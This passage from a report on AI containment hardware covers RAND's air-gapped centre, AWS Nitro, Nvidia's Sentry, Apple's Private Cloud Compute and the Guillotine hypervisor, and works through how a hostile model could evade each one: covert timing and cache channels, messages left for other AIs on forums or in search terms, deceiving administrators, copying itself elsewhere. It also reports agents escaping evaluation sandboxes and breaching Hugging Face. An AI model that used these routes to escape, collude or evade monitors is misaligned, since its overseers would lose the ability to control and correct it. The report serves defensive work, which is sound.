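1. The official types her question at a terminal in her office. The model cannot look up the river's level, so she includes it, along with the number of patients. An intake computer outside the barrier checks her identity and puts the question into a fixed form, with a request number and up to 4,000 characters of plain text.
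2. The question crosses the inbound diode, which prevents anything inside the centre from using this link to send data out.
3. A checking circuit discards any message that does not fit the form. This stops program files and administrators' commands from going further.
4. A verified protocol passes the question to the partition that holds the GPUs and the weights. It allows only questions, so a request to copy the weights or change the model's settings would fail even if it had somehow got past the circuit.
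5. The model writes an answer, and a second verified protocol passes it to a release partition. A circuit there cuts the answer to 2,000 characters of plain text, pads a shorter one to the same length and holds it until a set time. This prevents the model's partition from sending out files or signalling through the length and timing of its answers.
6. The answer crosses the outbound diode, which prevents anyone outside from using this link to send commands in.
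7. A delivery computer matches the answer to the request number and shows it to the official. If it arrived damaged, the computer cannot ask for another copy, so she has to submit the question again.

None of these checks depends on what the words mean, so a question written to trick the model can pass as easily as an honest one, and so can an answer that contains stolen data. If a thief could fill whole answers with pieces of the weights, stealing a model of one trillion bytes would take 500 million answers. That is about 16 years at one answer a second but only two months at 100 a second, so a busy centre would still need a limit on outgoing data like the one in the SL5 standard.

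The operator can restrict the output much further if she knows in advance what kinds of answer she needs. The official only has to choose among three hospitals, so a release circuit could pass nothing except "A", "B" or "C", which would let out at most 1.6 bits per question. This comes close to Lampson's masking. But the official would not see the model's reasons, and it would be unwise to evacuate a hospital based on a single letter.

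### From concept to circuit

RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit". The engineers start from the centre's purpose and carry each requirement down through the design to the electronics, adding only the features needed for that purpose. Comer and Young give an example of the early stages of such work. They used STPA, a safety engineering method that starts from the losses an organisation cannot accept rather than a list of possible attacks. They wrote down the steps of the process and a generic design, cut every step and feature they could do without, defined how each controlling part must behave, and then repeated the cycle.

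For example, if the unacceptable loss is a foreign state getting a copy of the weights, the designers start with a rule that only answers may leave the model's partition. At the next level down, they remove the remote-management port and the outgoing file service, since neither helps to answer a question. At the lowest level, they specify a release circuit that accepts only plain text. An inspector can trace any part of that circuit back to the loss it is meant to prevent. This would be hopeless in a general-purpose server, because most of the parts are there for other customers' needs.

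RAND wants formal verification for the protocols between partitions and formal methods for the components that need high assurance. Focusing the effort there is sensible because the software that runs a large model on GPUs is enormous and changes often, and nobody is close to proving it correct. A protocol that carries only questions has few possible states, so a proof can cover all of them. If the proof holds, a flaw in the GPU software may spoil an answer or stop the service, but it should not give data a new way out.

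The proof covers only what is in the specification. If the specification leaves out the timing of answers, a protocol can meet it and still leak information through timing.

Comer and Young also concede that the method depends on experts in each subject taking part, and that groups that stray from it need someone to guide them. Two teams could therefore follow the same steps and leave out different things.

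### Attackers outside and a hostile model inside

RAND says its design is meant to resist the most advanced states, and an AI attacking from outside would face the same barriers. Unlike AISI's simulated network, the RAND design would leave an outside AI with very little to reach. Beyond the intake and delivery computers, the AI could send only well-formed questions and would have no login page or management port to attack.

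An experiment by Eclypsium, a hardware security company, shows why the missing ports matter. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the company changed a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia server in less than a minute. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attacker needed network access to the server's management controller or to a processor that handles data traffic, and certain protections had to be off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. In a centre without remote management, an outsider would have no such access, even with those protections off.

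An AI that took over the official's terminal could still attack the model through the questions she is allowed to ask. It could try to talk the model out of its safeguards, or collect enough answers to train an imitation of it. A diode does not stop a poisoned file either. OPSWAT, which sells security equipment, cites the 2025 attack on Poland's energy infrastructure as an example in *Into the Breach*. A rule that admits only plain text keeps out programs but not misleading statements.

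The centre's better protection against weight theft also indirectly helps keep safeguards in place, since a thief could remove them from stolen weights, just as anyone can from published ones. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), secure hardware custody would make removing safeguards this way substantially harder but is "not a complete solution on its own".

The design does less to guard against a hostile model inside the data centre. RAND presents the model as the thing to protect and a state as the attacker, so any confinement of the model is largely a by-product, though still considerable. Fixed software should stop the model from installing tools, and without a package store or web access, it would have nothing like the services that OpenAI's agents used to get out. In the illustration, the model can send only text, and only to the people who asked for it.

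But those people can write back. A model can put a request in its answer, and whoever reads it can reply in the next question. If the reader is another AI with permission to use the service, the two can hold a conversation, and the diodes will not block it because each message travels in a permitted direction. The operator can make this harder by wiping, after each question, everything the model has stored, so that it cannot continue a plan from one user to the next. The operator can also allow only humans to submit questions, though a person may paste in text that an AI wrote. Neither measure helps if the model gives bad advice, which in the hospital example could do more harm than a leak.

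### Whether anyone could build it today

RAND argues that organisations can build these centres now with proven technologies. The claim is convincing for the diodes, which nuclear plants already use. In 2019 a company used standard parts to demonstrate a one-way fibre link that carried 100 gigabits a second, far more than plain-text questions and answers would need.

Most of the evidence on diodes comes from other uses, though. Scott (2015) found that they suit tasks in industrial networks such as copying data, monitoring equipment, managing backups and distributing patches, but are not a direct replacement for firewalls. Most of these tasks need data to travel only one way. A service that answers questions has to both receive and send data, so its security depends more on the checks than on the one-way links. Some of the test evidence is also not fully independent. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of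 US defence research programmes, tested a low-cost diode from the company Fend with a team that included Fend.

The verified protocols are less mature. Researchers have complained that current cross-domain products lack formal proofs. Others have proved safety properties of control protocols and tested the protocols on a model factory, but they call this a starting point. Verifying a small question-and-answer protocol seems feasible, although "proven" describes the proof techniques better than any product on sale.

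GPUs are the parts least suited to the concept-to-circuit method, because they are general-purpose chips whose full design customers cannot inspect. A builder can surround them with simple, verified parts, but cannot trace every circuit inside them back to a purpose. A chip altered in the factory would enter the centre with the approved deliveries. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the government map the supply chains for AI data centres and discourage buying components from China. This would help, but would take much longer than laying fibre.

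RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. National security is an easy fit because intelligence agencies already use models that cannot search the web. Emergency response fits less well. If the centre adopted the intermittent, delay-tolerant service that Comer and Young chose, it could help the county prepare evacuation plans in the spring, but the official could not rely on it while the river was rising. Agencies would probably need an ordinary model as a backup, and might well use it first in a real emergency.

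Fixed software also becomes outdated, and OpenAI's models now reach secret government networks within weeks of commercial release. Staff at a centre verified for one set of software would have to bring in each new model by hand and check whether the old proofs still apply. The proofs about the diodes and the text format would probably still hold, since they do not depend on which model writes the text. This may be the best practical argument for keeping the verified parts separate from the GPUs.

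The claim that the centres are ready to build is therefore best read as meaning that nobody has to invent anything first. RAND itself calls for detailed design and prototypes as the next step. It initiated the study itself and funded it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so the report is not evidence that a customer has ordered such a centre. RAND had the report peer-reviewed, but no outside review of the design appears to be public. A prototype could show what a design on paper cannot, such as how long an answer takes, how many questions officials have to send twice, and how often staff have to go inside to make repairs.

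## Servers policed by a separate processor or closed to administrators: AWS, Nvidia and Apple

RAND's data centre exists only as a design, and most AI models run on servers that stay connected to a network. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Nvidia and Apple have each built networked servers that restrict who or what can control them. AWS and Nvidia move part of the control from the main processor to a separate one. AWS and Apple say that their own staff cannot log in.

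### How AWS moved control off the main processor

AWS rents out virtual machines through its EC2 service. On a traditional server, the hypervisor relies on one privileged virtual machine, which runs the network and storage drivers and carries out administrators' commands. This virtual machine has a full operating system and shares the main processor with customers' programs. An intruder who broke into it, or an employee with the password, could control every other virtual machine on the server.

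AWS launched its Nitro System in 2017 to get rid of this privileged machine. According to AWS, it split the machine's functions among separate "Nitro cards", each with its own processor: one for networking, one for remote drives, one for drives inside the server and one that controls the rest. A small hypervisor stays on the main processor and does little more than divide up its time and memory. AWS says that all EC2 instances (rented virtual machines) launched since the beginning of 2018 run on Nitro.

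When a customer's model reads a file from a remote drive, the virtual machine sends the request to a Nitro card that appears to it as an ordinary drive. The card fetches the data over AWS's network and decrypts it, and the main processor never holds the encryption key. Another card applies the customer's firewall rules, so an agent that took over its whole virtual machine could not switch off that firewall, although it could switch off one running inside the virtual machine.

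AWS also rents whole servers without a hypervisor. The customer controls the main processor completely, so the cards have to protect AWS's network and other customers from that processor. AWS therefore has to assume that the main processor may be hostile, which is also the right assumption for a server that runs a capable agent.

The cards don't protect a customer who loses control of his AWS account. An AI that stole his credentials could change the firewall rules or copy his drives with ordinary commands, and the cards would carry them out.

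### What the security chip checks

A customer who rents a whole server could try to alter its firmware and spy on the next customer. AWS guards against this with the Nitro Security Chip, which sits on the main board and controls changes to the firmware stored there. It also helps the server start safely:

1. The controller card starts first, while the main processor and the management controller wait.
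2. The card's first instructions are in memory that nobody can rewrite. They check the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that software checks the piece after it.
3. Once the controller card is running, it checks the firmware of the main board.
4. The main processor starts only if its firmware is a version that AWS has approved.

AWS calls this a secure boot based on a "hardware root of trust", meaning the chain of checks begins with a part that software cannot change. The chip also sits between the management controller and the main processor, so AWS can block that route into a working server.

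These checks cover the firmware the server starts with. They can't show that approved firmware has no flaws, and they don't stop an intruder who takes over the software while it is running.

### Why AWS staff cannot log in

AWS claims there is "no mechanism" for its operators to access customers' virtual machines. It says in its white paper that the servers' design eliminates administrator access, and AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as making the same promise about data that customers send to GPUs and other AI chips. Staff manage the servers through a fixed set of commands, such as starting a virtual machine or attaching a drive. AWS says none of these commands lets staff read a customer's data.

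The cards and the hypervisor also never start outgoing connections while in service, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. A single hardened service listens on the network, and the parts behind it wait for commands and check that each is valid. This makes some break-ins easier to notice, because any attempt by these parts to connect to the outside would be abnormal. The customer's virtual machine, and any agent in it, can still start connections.

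The lack of a login protects customers from bribed or careless employees. It also helps against an outside AI, which could not use a stolen staff password to open a session on the server.

But AWS employees write the software on the cards, and a malicious or mistaken update could add the access that the design leaves out. AWS requires signed updates, which keeps outsiders from installing their own, but customers have to trust the company's process for deciding what to sign.

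### What NCC Group reviewed

In its slides, AWS (2026) offers several kinds of evidence for its claims, including a new white paper on isolation software with a mathematical proof. The main outside evidence is a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group. AWS describes it as an "architecture review" that affirmed all of Nitro's security claims.

An architecture review checks whether a design supports the claims made about it. It is well suited to checking the claim that staff have no login, because a reviewer can search the design for any command or service that would give them one. It is a poor way to find programming errors, and it cannot show that every server in AWS's data centres matches the design. Evidence on those points would require a review of the code and an inspection of working servers. The AWS review is also three years old, and AWS has changed the system since.

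AWS has also written the restrictions on its operators into its service terms. This gives a customer a legal claim if AWS breaks its promise, but a legal claim can't undo the theft of a model.

### Which parts of Nvidia's platform are hardware

Nitro protects customers from AWS and from each other, and leaves each customer to control their own programs. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform is meant for customers whose own programs may misbehave. Nvidia launched it on 28 September, citing reports from AI labs of agents that had broken out of evaluation environments (Nvidia, 2026).

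The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox. A program called the supervisor runs beside the sandbox and checks the agent's outgoing requests against the operator's policy. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps real passwords out of the sandbox and adds them to a request only after the request passes the checks.

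OpenShell includes a "policy prover" that uses formal logic to check whether the agent's permissions stay within limits set by the operator. If they don't, the prover gives an example of an action that would exceed them. This check is useful because long policies are easy to get wrong. The prover verifies only the permissions, so a flaw in the software that enforces them could still let an agent out of the sandbox. OpenShell also relies on the kernel to restrict the sandbox, so a kernel flaw could undo its protection.

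Sentry is a watchdog meant to keep working if the agent gets past OpenShell. It runs on BlueField-4, a card that handles a server's network and storage traffic and has its own 64-core processor. Sentry inspects requests and applies rules using Nvidia's programmable DOCA software rather than a fixed circuit, although Nvidia says that it enforces security "in silicon".

| Part | What it is | Where it works |
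|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Software | On the server's CPU, like the agent |
| Sentry | Software and the card's hardware | On the BlueField-4 card |
| Network rules | Settings that hardware applies | In the BlueField-4 and the server's other network cards |

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes Sentry as an optional layer, so a company may say that it uses the platform without having a hardware watchdog. In December Nvidia named IBM, Palantir and Databricks among the companies that had adopted OpenShell, which runs without Sentry.

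### Where Nvidia enforces network rules

A GPU server has many network ports, and a processor that monitors one of them could miss traffic on the others. In Nvidia's newest servers, BlueField-4 also controls the ConnectX-9 network cards, which connect the GPUs to those in other servers. BlueField-4 sends rules to these cards over dedicated connections, and the cards apply them to the data passing through. Nvidia says this gives BlueField control of all network traffic into and out of the server for the first time.

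The server's own operating system does not manage these cards, so an agent that took over the operating system could try to send data but could not rewrite the rules that block the transfer.

BlueField-4 also sits between the agent and its model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). An agent is largely an ordinary program on a CPU. It sends a description of the situation to a model on a GPU server, receives the next step, carries it out and repeats the process. If Sentry cuts the connection, the program gets no new decisions from the model. Programs the agent has already started may keep running, so Sentry would also have to block their network access.

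### What "quarantine in milliseconds" means

Nvidia's press release says that if an agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". Nvidia uses the vaguer phrase "millisecond-scale" on its website. The company doesn't specify whether it measures this time from when the agent makes the attempt or from when Sentry recognises it, and the difference could be large.

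A network card can recognize a violation almost immediately if the rule is simple, such as a list of forbidden addresses, and drop the first packet sent to one of them. But an agent that misuses a permitted service may look normal for days. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so being able to cut the connection within a few milliseconds would barely have shortened the delay.

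Even a very fast quarantine can let data out if the connection was already open. At 1 gigabit a second, an agent could send 1.25 megabytes in ten milliseconds. That is about a millionth of a terabyte of weights, but as much text as a long novel and more than enough for a list of passwords.

An automatic stop would be valuable even if it took a minute. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring raised an alert promptly, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for hours. A separate processor that could cut the connection without help from the training software might have ended the run much sooner.

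### Whether the platform would have stopped the July attack

In ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano says the platform "could have stopped" the Hugging Face breach if AI labs had used it early on. Whether he is right depends on the rules OpenAI would have written.

A rule that let the agents download packages but not upload files would probably have prevented the message board in OpenAI's package store. But the agents reached the internet through a flaw in the store, and a check on their requests might have missed the one that triggered the flaw if it looked like an ordinary download. A second rule could have let the store itself connect only to a few package sites, but OpenAI would have needed to place that rule around a service it did not yet know was vulnerable.

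Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* makes a similar point about the platform in general, noting that Sentry enforces predetermined boundaries and cannot prevent every harmful action.

No independent test of Sentry appears to be public. Nvidia says more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and the testing company Irregular, are working with the platform's technologies. This shows commercial interest, but Nvidia's announcement includes no results from any of them. A convincing test would give agents full control of a server's CPU, as OpenAI's red team did with its own hosts, and measure what they could send out before Sentry stopped them.

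### Apple's five requirements

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The user's data has to leave the device, and Apple designed the servers so that nobody else can read it, including Apple's own staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* set out five requirements in 2024:

- **No retained data.** A server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. The server also discards the encryption keys for its working storage at each restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.
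- **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical limits have to enforce the privacy promises, so that they do not depend on staff following a policy.
- **No privileged runtime access.** Staff have no remote login or debugging tool that would let them see users' data, even during an outage.
- **No targeting.** An attacker must not be able to single out one user's data without attacking the system as a whole.
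- **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers must be able to examine the software and confirm that it is what the servers run.

ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* reproduces Apple's condition that an attacker could not target an individual's data "without attempting a broad compromise of the entire PCC system". Press reports sometimes overstate this rule, as when 9to5Mac writes that even an attacker inside an Apple facility would have "no technical means" of targeting an individual's data.

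Apple makes it difficult to target a particular person by hiding who sent each request. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) lists anonymous authorisation among the design's main parts. It lets a device prove that it may use the service without identifying its owner. A relay run by another company also hides the device's internet address. An attacker who took over one server in a thousand would see roughly one request in a thousand, from people he could not choose. To be sure of reading a particular person's next request, he would have to take over nearly all the servers, which would give Apple many more chances to notice.

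### How a phone refuses a server

Willison (2024), a software developer, asked how anyone could ensure that a future change to the code would not break the privacy promise. AWS's answer is mostly its internal process and its contract. Apple's is a public log of the software, which every device consults before it sends a request:

1. Apple finishes a new version of the server software and enters a checksum of it in the log. Apple can add entries but cannot secretly remove or change old ones, because anyone with an earlier copy could detect the difference.
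2. Apple publishes the software image, a complete copy of what the server runs, for researchers to study.
3. When a server starts, a security chip checks its software. The server can then issue an attestation that contains the checksum and a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only this server can read.
4. The phone receives attestations from several servers, checks their signatures and looks for their checksums in the log.
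5. The phone encrypts the request for servers that passed. A server with unlisted software gets no request it can read.

The phone performs the check, so an intruder who controlled Apple's data centre could block a request but could not make the phone skip the check. However, Apple could remove the check through an update to the phone. The log therefore protects users from a secret change to the servers, but they still have to trust Apple with the software on their phones.

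A log entry shows that the software is public, but the software may still have flaws. To help researchers look for flaws, Apple lets them inspect releases, check the log's consistency, and run the server software on a Mac, as MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports. Apple also published the source code of some components. It pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*.

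Researchers can use the simulated server on a Mac to find software flaws, but they can learn little from it about the real servers' chips, which they cannot take home and examine. Users have to take Apple's word that the chips are genuine and sign only true statements.

ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies, found that Apple revised the security guide on 7 July 2026 and now describes eight core principles. They include several of the original requirements, such as the ban on privileged access. ConductAtlas classed the revision as a change in transparency, so this is not evidence that Apple changed the servers.

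### Who each design keeps out

The three designs protect against different people and programs:

| Threat | AWS Nitro | Nvidia's platform with Sentry | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls the main processor | The cards still enforce the network rules | Sentry can still watch and block traffic | Phones refuse unlisted software, but a later break-in remains possible |
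| An agent breaks its owner's rules | Only the customer's network rules restrict it | Sentry can stop it if it breaks a rule in the policy | The server runs only approved software and keeps no data between requests |
| An administrator wants to read users' data | AWS staff have no login, but the customer's own staff may | The operator's staff may see more than before | Apple's staff have no login |

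The last row shows a conflict between monitoring an agent and protecting its users' privacy. Sentry inspects an agent's requests and the responses to them, and records what the agent did. Someone must be able to read that record, which may contain users' private data. Apple avoids keeping such records, so its staff would have little evidence for investigating a model that misbehaved.

An operator can partly avoid this conflict by letting an automatic monitor read everything and showing staff only the alerts. The monitor then becomes a valuable target for attackers, and staff have to judge each alert with little context.

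None of the three designs closes every covert channel. The Nitro cards, for example, cannot detect a signal that stays inside a shared processor, though a customer can avoid sharing by renting the whole server.

### Flaws in the control processor

A separate control processor is itself a computer with its own software and flaws, and it often has more privileges than the computer it guards. The management controller is the oldest example. In Eclypsium's experiment, an attacker could change a model's weights through either the management controller or a processor that handles data traffic, as BlueField does.

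AWS keeps the control computers small by giving each card a narrow task, leaving out the login and exposing one service to the network. This leaves fewer places for flaws, and a flaw in the storage card does not necessarily give an intruder control of networking. The controller card is still critical because it manages the others. Customers cannot examine its software, so they depend on AWS and its chosen reviewers to find flaws.

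Nvidia relies mainly on separation. TrendAI, a security company that builds on Nvidia's cards, says in *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA* that monitoring continues even if an intruder takes over the server's operating system. This addresses a flaw in the server but not one in the card.

Another weakness of Sentry is that it has to read what the agent sends. An agent that found a flaw in Sentry might take over the processor that sets the network rules, so an operator should guard Sentry as carefully as OpenAI now guards other software that handles a model's output.

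Apple publishes its software images so that outside researchers can find mistakes it missed. Its security chip has a narrower job than BlueField-4. A flaw in that chip would be more serious than one in the software, because a server might then attest to software it was not running, and phones would send it requests. Apple says it inspects server parts before installing them, which may catch a tampered chip but not a design error in a genuine one.

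Apple's approach would suit Nvidia's platform. OpenShell is already open source, but Sentry needs the scrutiny more because it is the layer that must still work after OpenShell fails. Operators can take a simpler precaution themselves by putting BlueField's management port on an isolated network, as Nvidia advises for management controllers.

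## Guillotine: a proposed hypervisor on separate processor cores

Nvidia's Sentry watches an agent from a separate card in the server. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) proposed a bigger change to the server. The AI model would run on some processor cores, the units of a processor that each run programs independently, and the software controlling it would run on others, with separate memory. They presented the idea at a computer-systems workshop more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

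Mickens and colleagues treat the model as the attacker in their design. It has finished training, answers requests, and may try to escape its sandbox by accident or on purpose. They particularly want to prevent it from studying the sandbox to learn how to escape, and from repeatedly improving itself. They do not cover training, which is when some of OpenAI's agents escaped.

### What a guest and an ordinary hypervisor share

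On an ordinary server, a virtual machine and the hypervisor take turns on the same core. When the virtual machine needs an operation that only the hypervisor may perform, the core switches to the hypervisor's code and back. The processor stops the virtual machine from reading the hypervisor's memory directly. But to save time, the core keeps copies of recently used data and predictions of what a program will do next. The virtual machine and the hypervisor both leave traces in this stored information, so one can learn about the other by timing its own instructions.

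Cloud companies worry that such side channels will reveal customers' secrets, while Mickens and colleagues are concerned that a model could use them to work out how its own sandbox operates.

Separate cores are a good remedy, judging by the flaws found so far. Castes and Baumann (2024), in *Sharing is leaking*, reviewed processor flaws disclosed since 2018 that broke the isolation between programs. More than 30 of them did not let an attacker on one core steal data from another. Only one leak between cores was serious enough for the processor's maker to issue a warning and for cloud companies to act. Another flaw worked over a network, but it leaked fewer than 10 bits an hour in a cloud, so stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take more than a day.

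In *Reflections on core gapping*, Castes says the idea came from noticing that almost all the attacks he wanted to stop needed untrusted software to run on the victim's core. He and Baumann modified the trusted firmware on an Arm system so that a customer's virtual machine never shares a core with the hypervisor or other customers. Virtual machines on the prototype ran about as fast as ordinary ones on the same number of cores, and some programs ran faster because nothing else displaced their data from the core's caches.

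The change would also reduce cloud companies' flexibility less than one might expect. In *Core slicing*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) found that Amazon and Microsoft already give most of their virtual machines whole cores. They proposed small hardware changes that would let each customer's operating system run directly on its own cores, with its own memory and devices and no hypervisor beneath it.

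Both designs leave some leaks between cores. For example, the cores on a chip usually share a large last-level cache, and Castes and Baumann's guarantees don't cover leaks through this cache, power use or radio emissions. Guillotine goes further by giving the hypervisor its own caches and memory. It is also designed to protect the machine's owner from the program, whereas the earlier designs mainly protect a customer's program from the owner.

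Mickens and colleagues say much less about separating two models on one machine. If both ran on cores that shared a cache, they could probably signal to each other through it, as OpenAI's agents did between virtual machines. To rule this out, an operator would have to give each model its own machine, which would cost more.

### What the hypervisor's cores can do

The model's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, so a software flaw could not let the model read it directly. The hypervisor's cores can reach the model's side through private control connections, which the model cannot use. Through them the hypervisor can:

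- pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off;
- read and change the memory and internal state of a paused core;
- set an alarm for when the model reaches a particular instruction or memory location;
- erase everything left in the core's caches and predictors.

The last power deals with an unusual covert channel in which a model would be both sender and receiver, hiding information in its own core and retrieving it later.

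The hypervisor also fixes which parts of memory may contain programs. The model's cores then cannot change those programs or run new ones from elsewhere in memory. Mickens and colleagues want this restriction to stop a model from improving itself by adding new code. They say the hardware for it is cheap and compare it to a protection that Apple already uses for its operating systems.

This rule does not block all new programs, because a program can follow instructions that the processor treats as data. If the approved software includes a Python interpreter, the model can still write and run new Python scripts. Removing the interpreter would prevent this, but a coding agent would then need a separate computer to run its code. The rule would also stop many web browsers from working properly, because they turn parts of a web page into new machine code as they run.

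Because it runs on separate cores, the hypervisor does not need the complicated features that would divide memory between itself and the model or handle most of the model's internal errors. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* calls this simplification the most valuable idea in the proposal. Edera sells hypervisors for AI, so it has an interest in the subject, but the argument is sound because a smaller hypervisor has fewer places for flaws. Mickens and colleagues also want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is correct. Researchers have already produced such proofs for small operating-system kernels.

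### One network request

A model on Guillotine cannot use a network card, drive or GPU directly. It has to go through a "port", a permission from the hypervisor to use one particular device. Suppose a bank's model needs this morning's exchange rates from an outside server:

1. The model writes its request in a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor.
2. Writing to the port's address there sends an interrupt, a signal that makes a hypervisor core stop and look. A filter limits the number of interrupts so that the model can't overwhelm the core.
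3. The hypervisor core reads the request and decides whether it is reasonable. It can record, change or refuse it.
4. If it approves, it uses the network card to open an encrypted connection and fetch the rates.
5. It puts the reply in the shared memory and sends an interrupt to the model's core.
6. The model reads the rates and carries on.

Cloud companies often let a virtual machine exchange data directly with a network card because it is faster. Mickens and colleagues forbid this so that the hypervisor can check all data passing between the two.

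The model and the hypervisor still interact through the shared memory. A model could time the replies to learn something about how busy the hypervisor is, and a flaw in the code that reads requests could let the model attack the hypervisor. Delivering replies at fixed intervals would hide the timing, as Lampson's masking does, but would slow every request.

The check also has to recognise a harmful request. Edera points out that a model which can write convincing emails can influence what people do without escaping.

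### Six levels of isolation

Mickens and colleagues define six levels, from normal operation to the destruction of the building's equipment:

| Level | What happens | How staff could restore service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports under the usual checks | Already running |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more | Lift the restrictions |
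| 3. Severed | The model can use no ports, but its cores stay on | Reopen the ports |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| 5. Decapitation | As for offline, but the equipment damages the cables | Replace the cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Build a new system |

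The control console, an administrators' computer, manages changes in isolation. A detector that watches for misbehaviour can send the console an alarm. The hypervisor can tighten isolation by itself but cannot loosen it.

The severed level is probably the most useful in an investigation because the model can no longer reach anything outside, but staff can still examine its memory or watch how it responds to simulated devices. Once the cores lose power, ordinary memory soon loses its contents, including some of the evidence.

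Physical disconnection has the further advantage that a model that had taken over every piece of software could reopen a port but could not plug a cable back in. However, cutting the cables does not stop copies of the model running elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that an AI is much harder to shut down once it has spread widely to personal computers and other machines outside data centres. If a model had copied itself elsewhere in the weeks before OpenAI noticed its agents' internet access, even immolation would not have stopped those copies.

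Edera compares the cable cutting, flooding and burning to science fiction and questions whether the threat is realistic. The 2026 breaches make escape harder to dismiss, but they do little to justify the most destructive level. Once staff have disconnected the network and power, burning the equipment protects only against somebody reconnecting it or stealing the drives. Staff could avoid most of that danger by removing and destroying the drives.

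### When the heartbeat stops

The hypervisor's cores and the control console regularly exchange a short "heartbeat" signal. If either side misses one, Guillotine goes offline. A model therefore gains nothing by cutting the administrators' connection to stop them from intervening.

The rule could also cause many accidental shutdowns. Mickens and colleagues do not specify the interval between heartbeats. If the console sent one every second and each had a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, the system would shut down by accident about every 12 days. Waiting for three missed heartbeats in a row would make these accidents extremely rare if the losses were independent, and would delay a real shutdown by only two seconds.

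Heartbeats protect better against a broken connection than against a successful break-in. They show that the other side is running, but not that administrators still control it, since an attacker who took over the hypervisor could keep sending the signal.

A sudden shutdown can be dangerous too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a system may have to hand over a critical task, such as driving, when it stops. A model that answers letters can go offline without a replacement, but one that controls a chemical plant needs a simpler backup system that can take over at once. The operator should test that backup before relying on the heartbeat rule.

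### Seven administrators

Seven administrators share control of the console. At least five must agree to relax isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. A tamper-resistant device enforces the vote. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers to favour safety and to protect against a model that persuades or deceives some of the administrators.

Suppose the model controls some of the votes and the remaining administrators always vote correctly. The model then needs five votes to relax isolation. It also needs at least five to prevent the administrators from tightening isolation, because it must leave fewer than three of them free to vote.

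If each administrator has an independent 10 percent chance of being under the model's control, the chance for each number is:

- five: 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² = 0.01701 percent
- six: 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 = 0.00063 percent
- seven: 0.1⁷ = 0.00001 percent

The 21 is the number of ways to choose five people out of seven, and the 7 is the number of ways to choose six. The chances add up to about 0.018 percent, or one in 5,700. With a single administrator, the chance would be 10 percent.

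The assumption of independence is doubtful. The administrators may work for the same company, read the same reports and see the same screen. A model that could put false information on that screen might deceive them all at once. If the calculation included even a 1 percent chance of a single deception persuading all seven, the risk would be more than 50 times the calculated figure. Choosing administrators from different organisations would help, especially if some of them never read anything the model writes.

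The low threshold for tightening is also dangerous, because three administrators can move the system to any stricter level, including immolation. An outside attacker who controlled three votes could therefore destroy a company's data centre without breaking into the hypervisor. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least three administrators are compromised is about 2.6 percent. It would be safer to let three administrators take the system offline, which is reversible, and require five for the two destructive levels.

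### Contact with other AI systems

Mickens and colleagues also want to stop models from working together to improve each other. When a Guillotine hypervisor opened a network connection, it would present a certificate, a digital identity document like the one a bank's website sends to a browser. A government AI regulator would sign the certificate, and one field would identify the holder as a Guillotine hypervisor.

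This certificate shows an ordinary server that it is connected to a potentially dangerous model, so the server can handle the model's requests with extra caution. If the receiver is another Guillotine hypervisor, it refuses the connection.

The refusal covers only direct connections between two Guillotine systems. Two models could still exchange messages if one posted on a public forum and the other read the post. Each hypervisor would receive an ordinary website's certificate, so this rule would not block either connection. OpenAI's agents communicated similarly through the company's package store.

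The rule also does not cover an AI that runs on an ordinary server. The public chatbot that OpenAI's agent questioned in September would not have had a Guillotine certificate. Even if a law required the most dangerous models to run on Guillotine, less capable ones could still answer questions, pass on messages or run code.

All these messages would go through a monitored port, so the hypervisor could read them, but it might not recognise a forum post as a message for another AI. Restricting the model to a list of approved websites would help more, particularly if it could read the sites but not post on them. Even then, the model could leave messages in its search terms, because some websites display what visitors search for to others.

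A complete ban would also prevent useful cooperation, for example between one model that writes software and another that tests it. A company could get around the ban by connecting its models through an ordinary server, which would recreate the gap. A supervised channel that limits what the models may send would be easier to check than an improvised one.

### The GPUs behind the ports

Guillotine's model cores belong to the server's CPU, but GPUs do most of the computation for a large model. Mickens and colleagues treat a GPU as another device accessed through a port. The model cores mostly prepare requests and send instructions to the GPUs.

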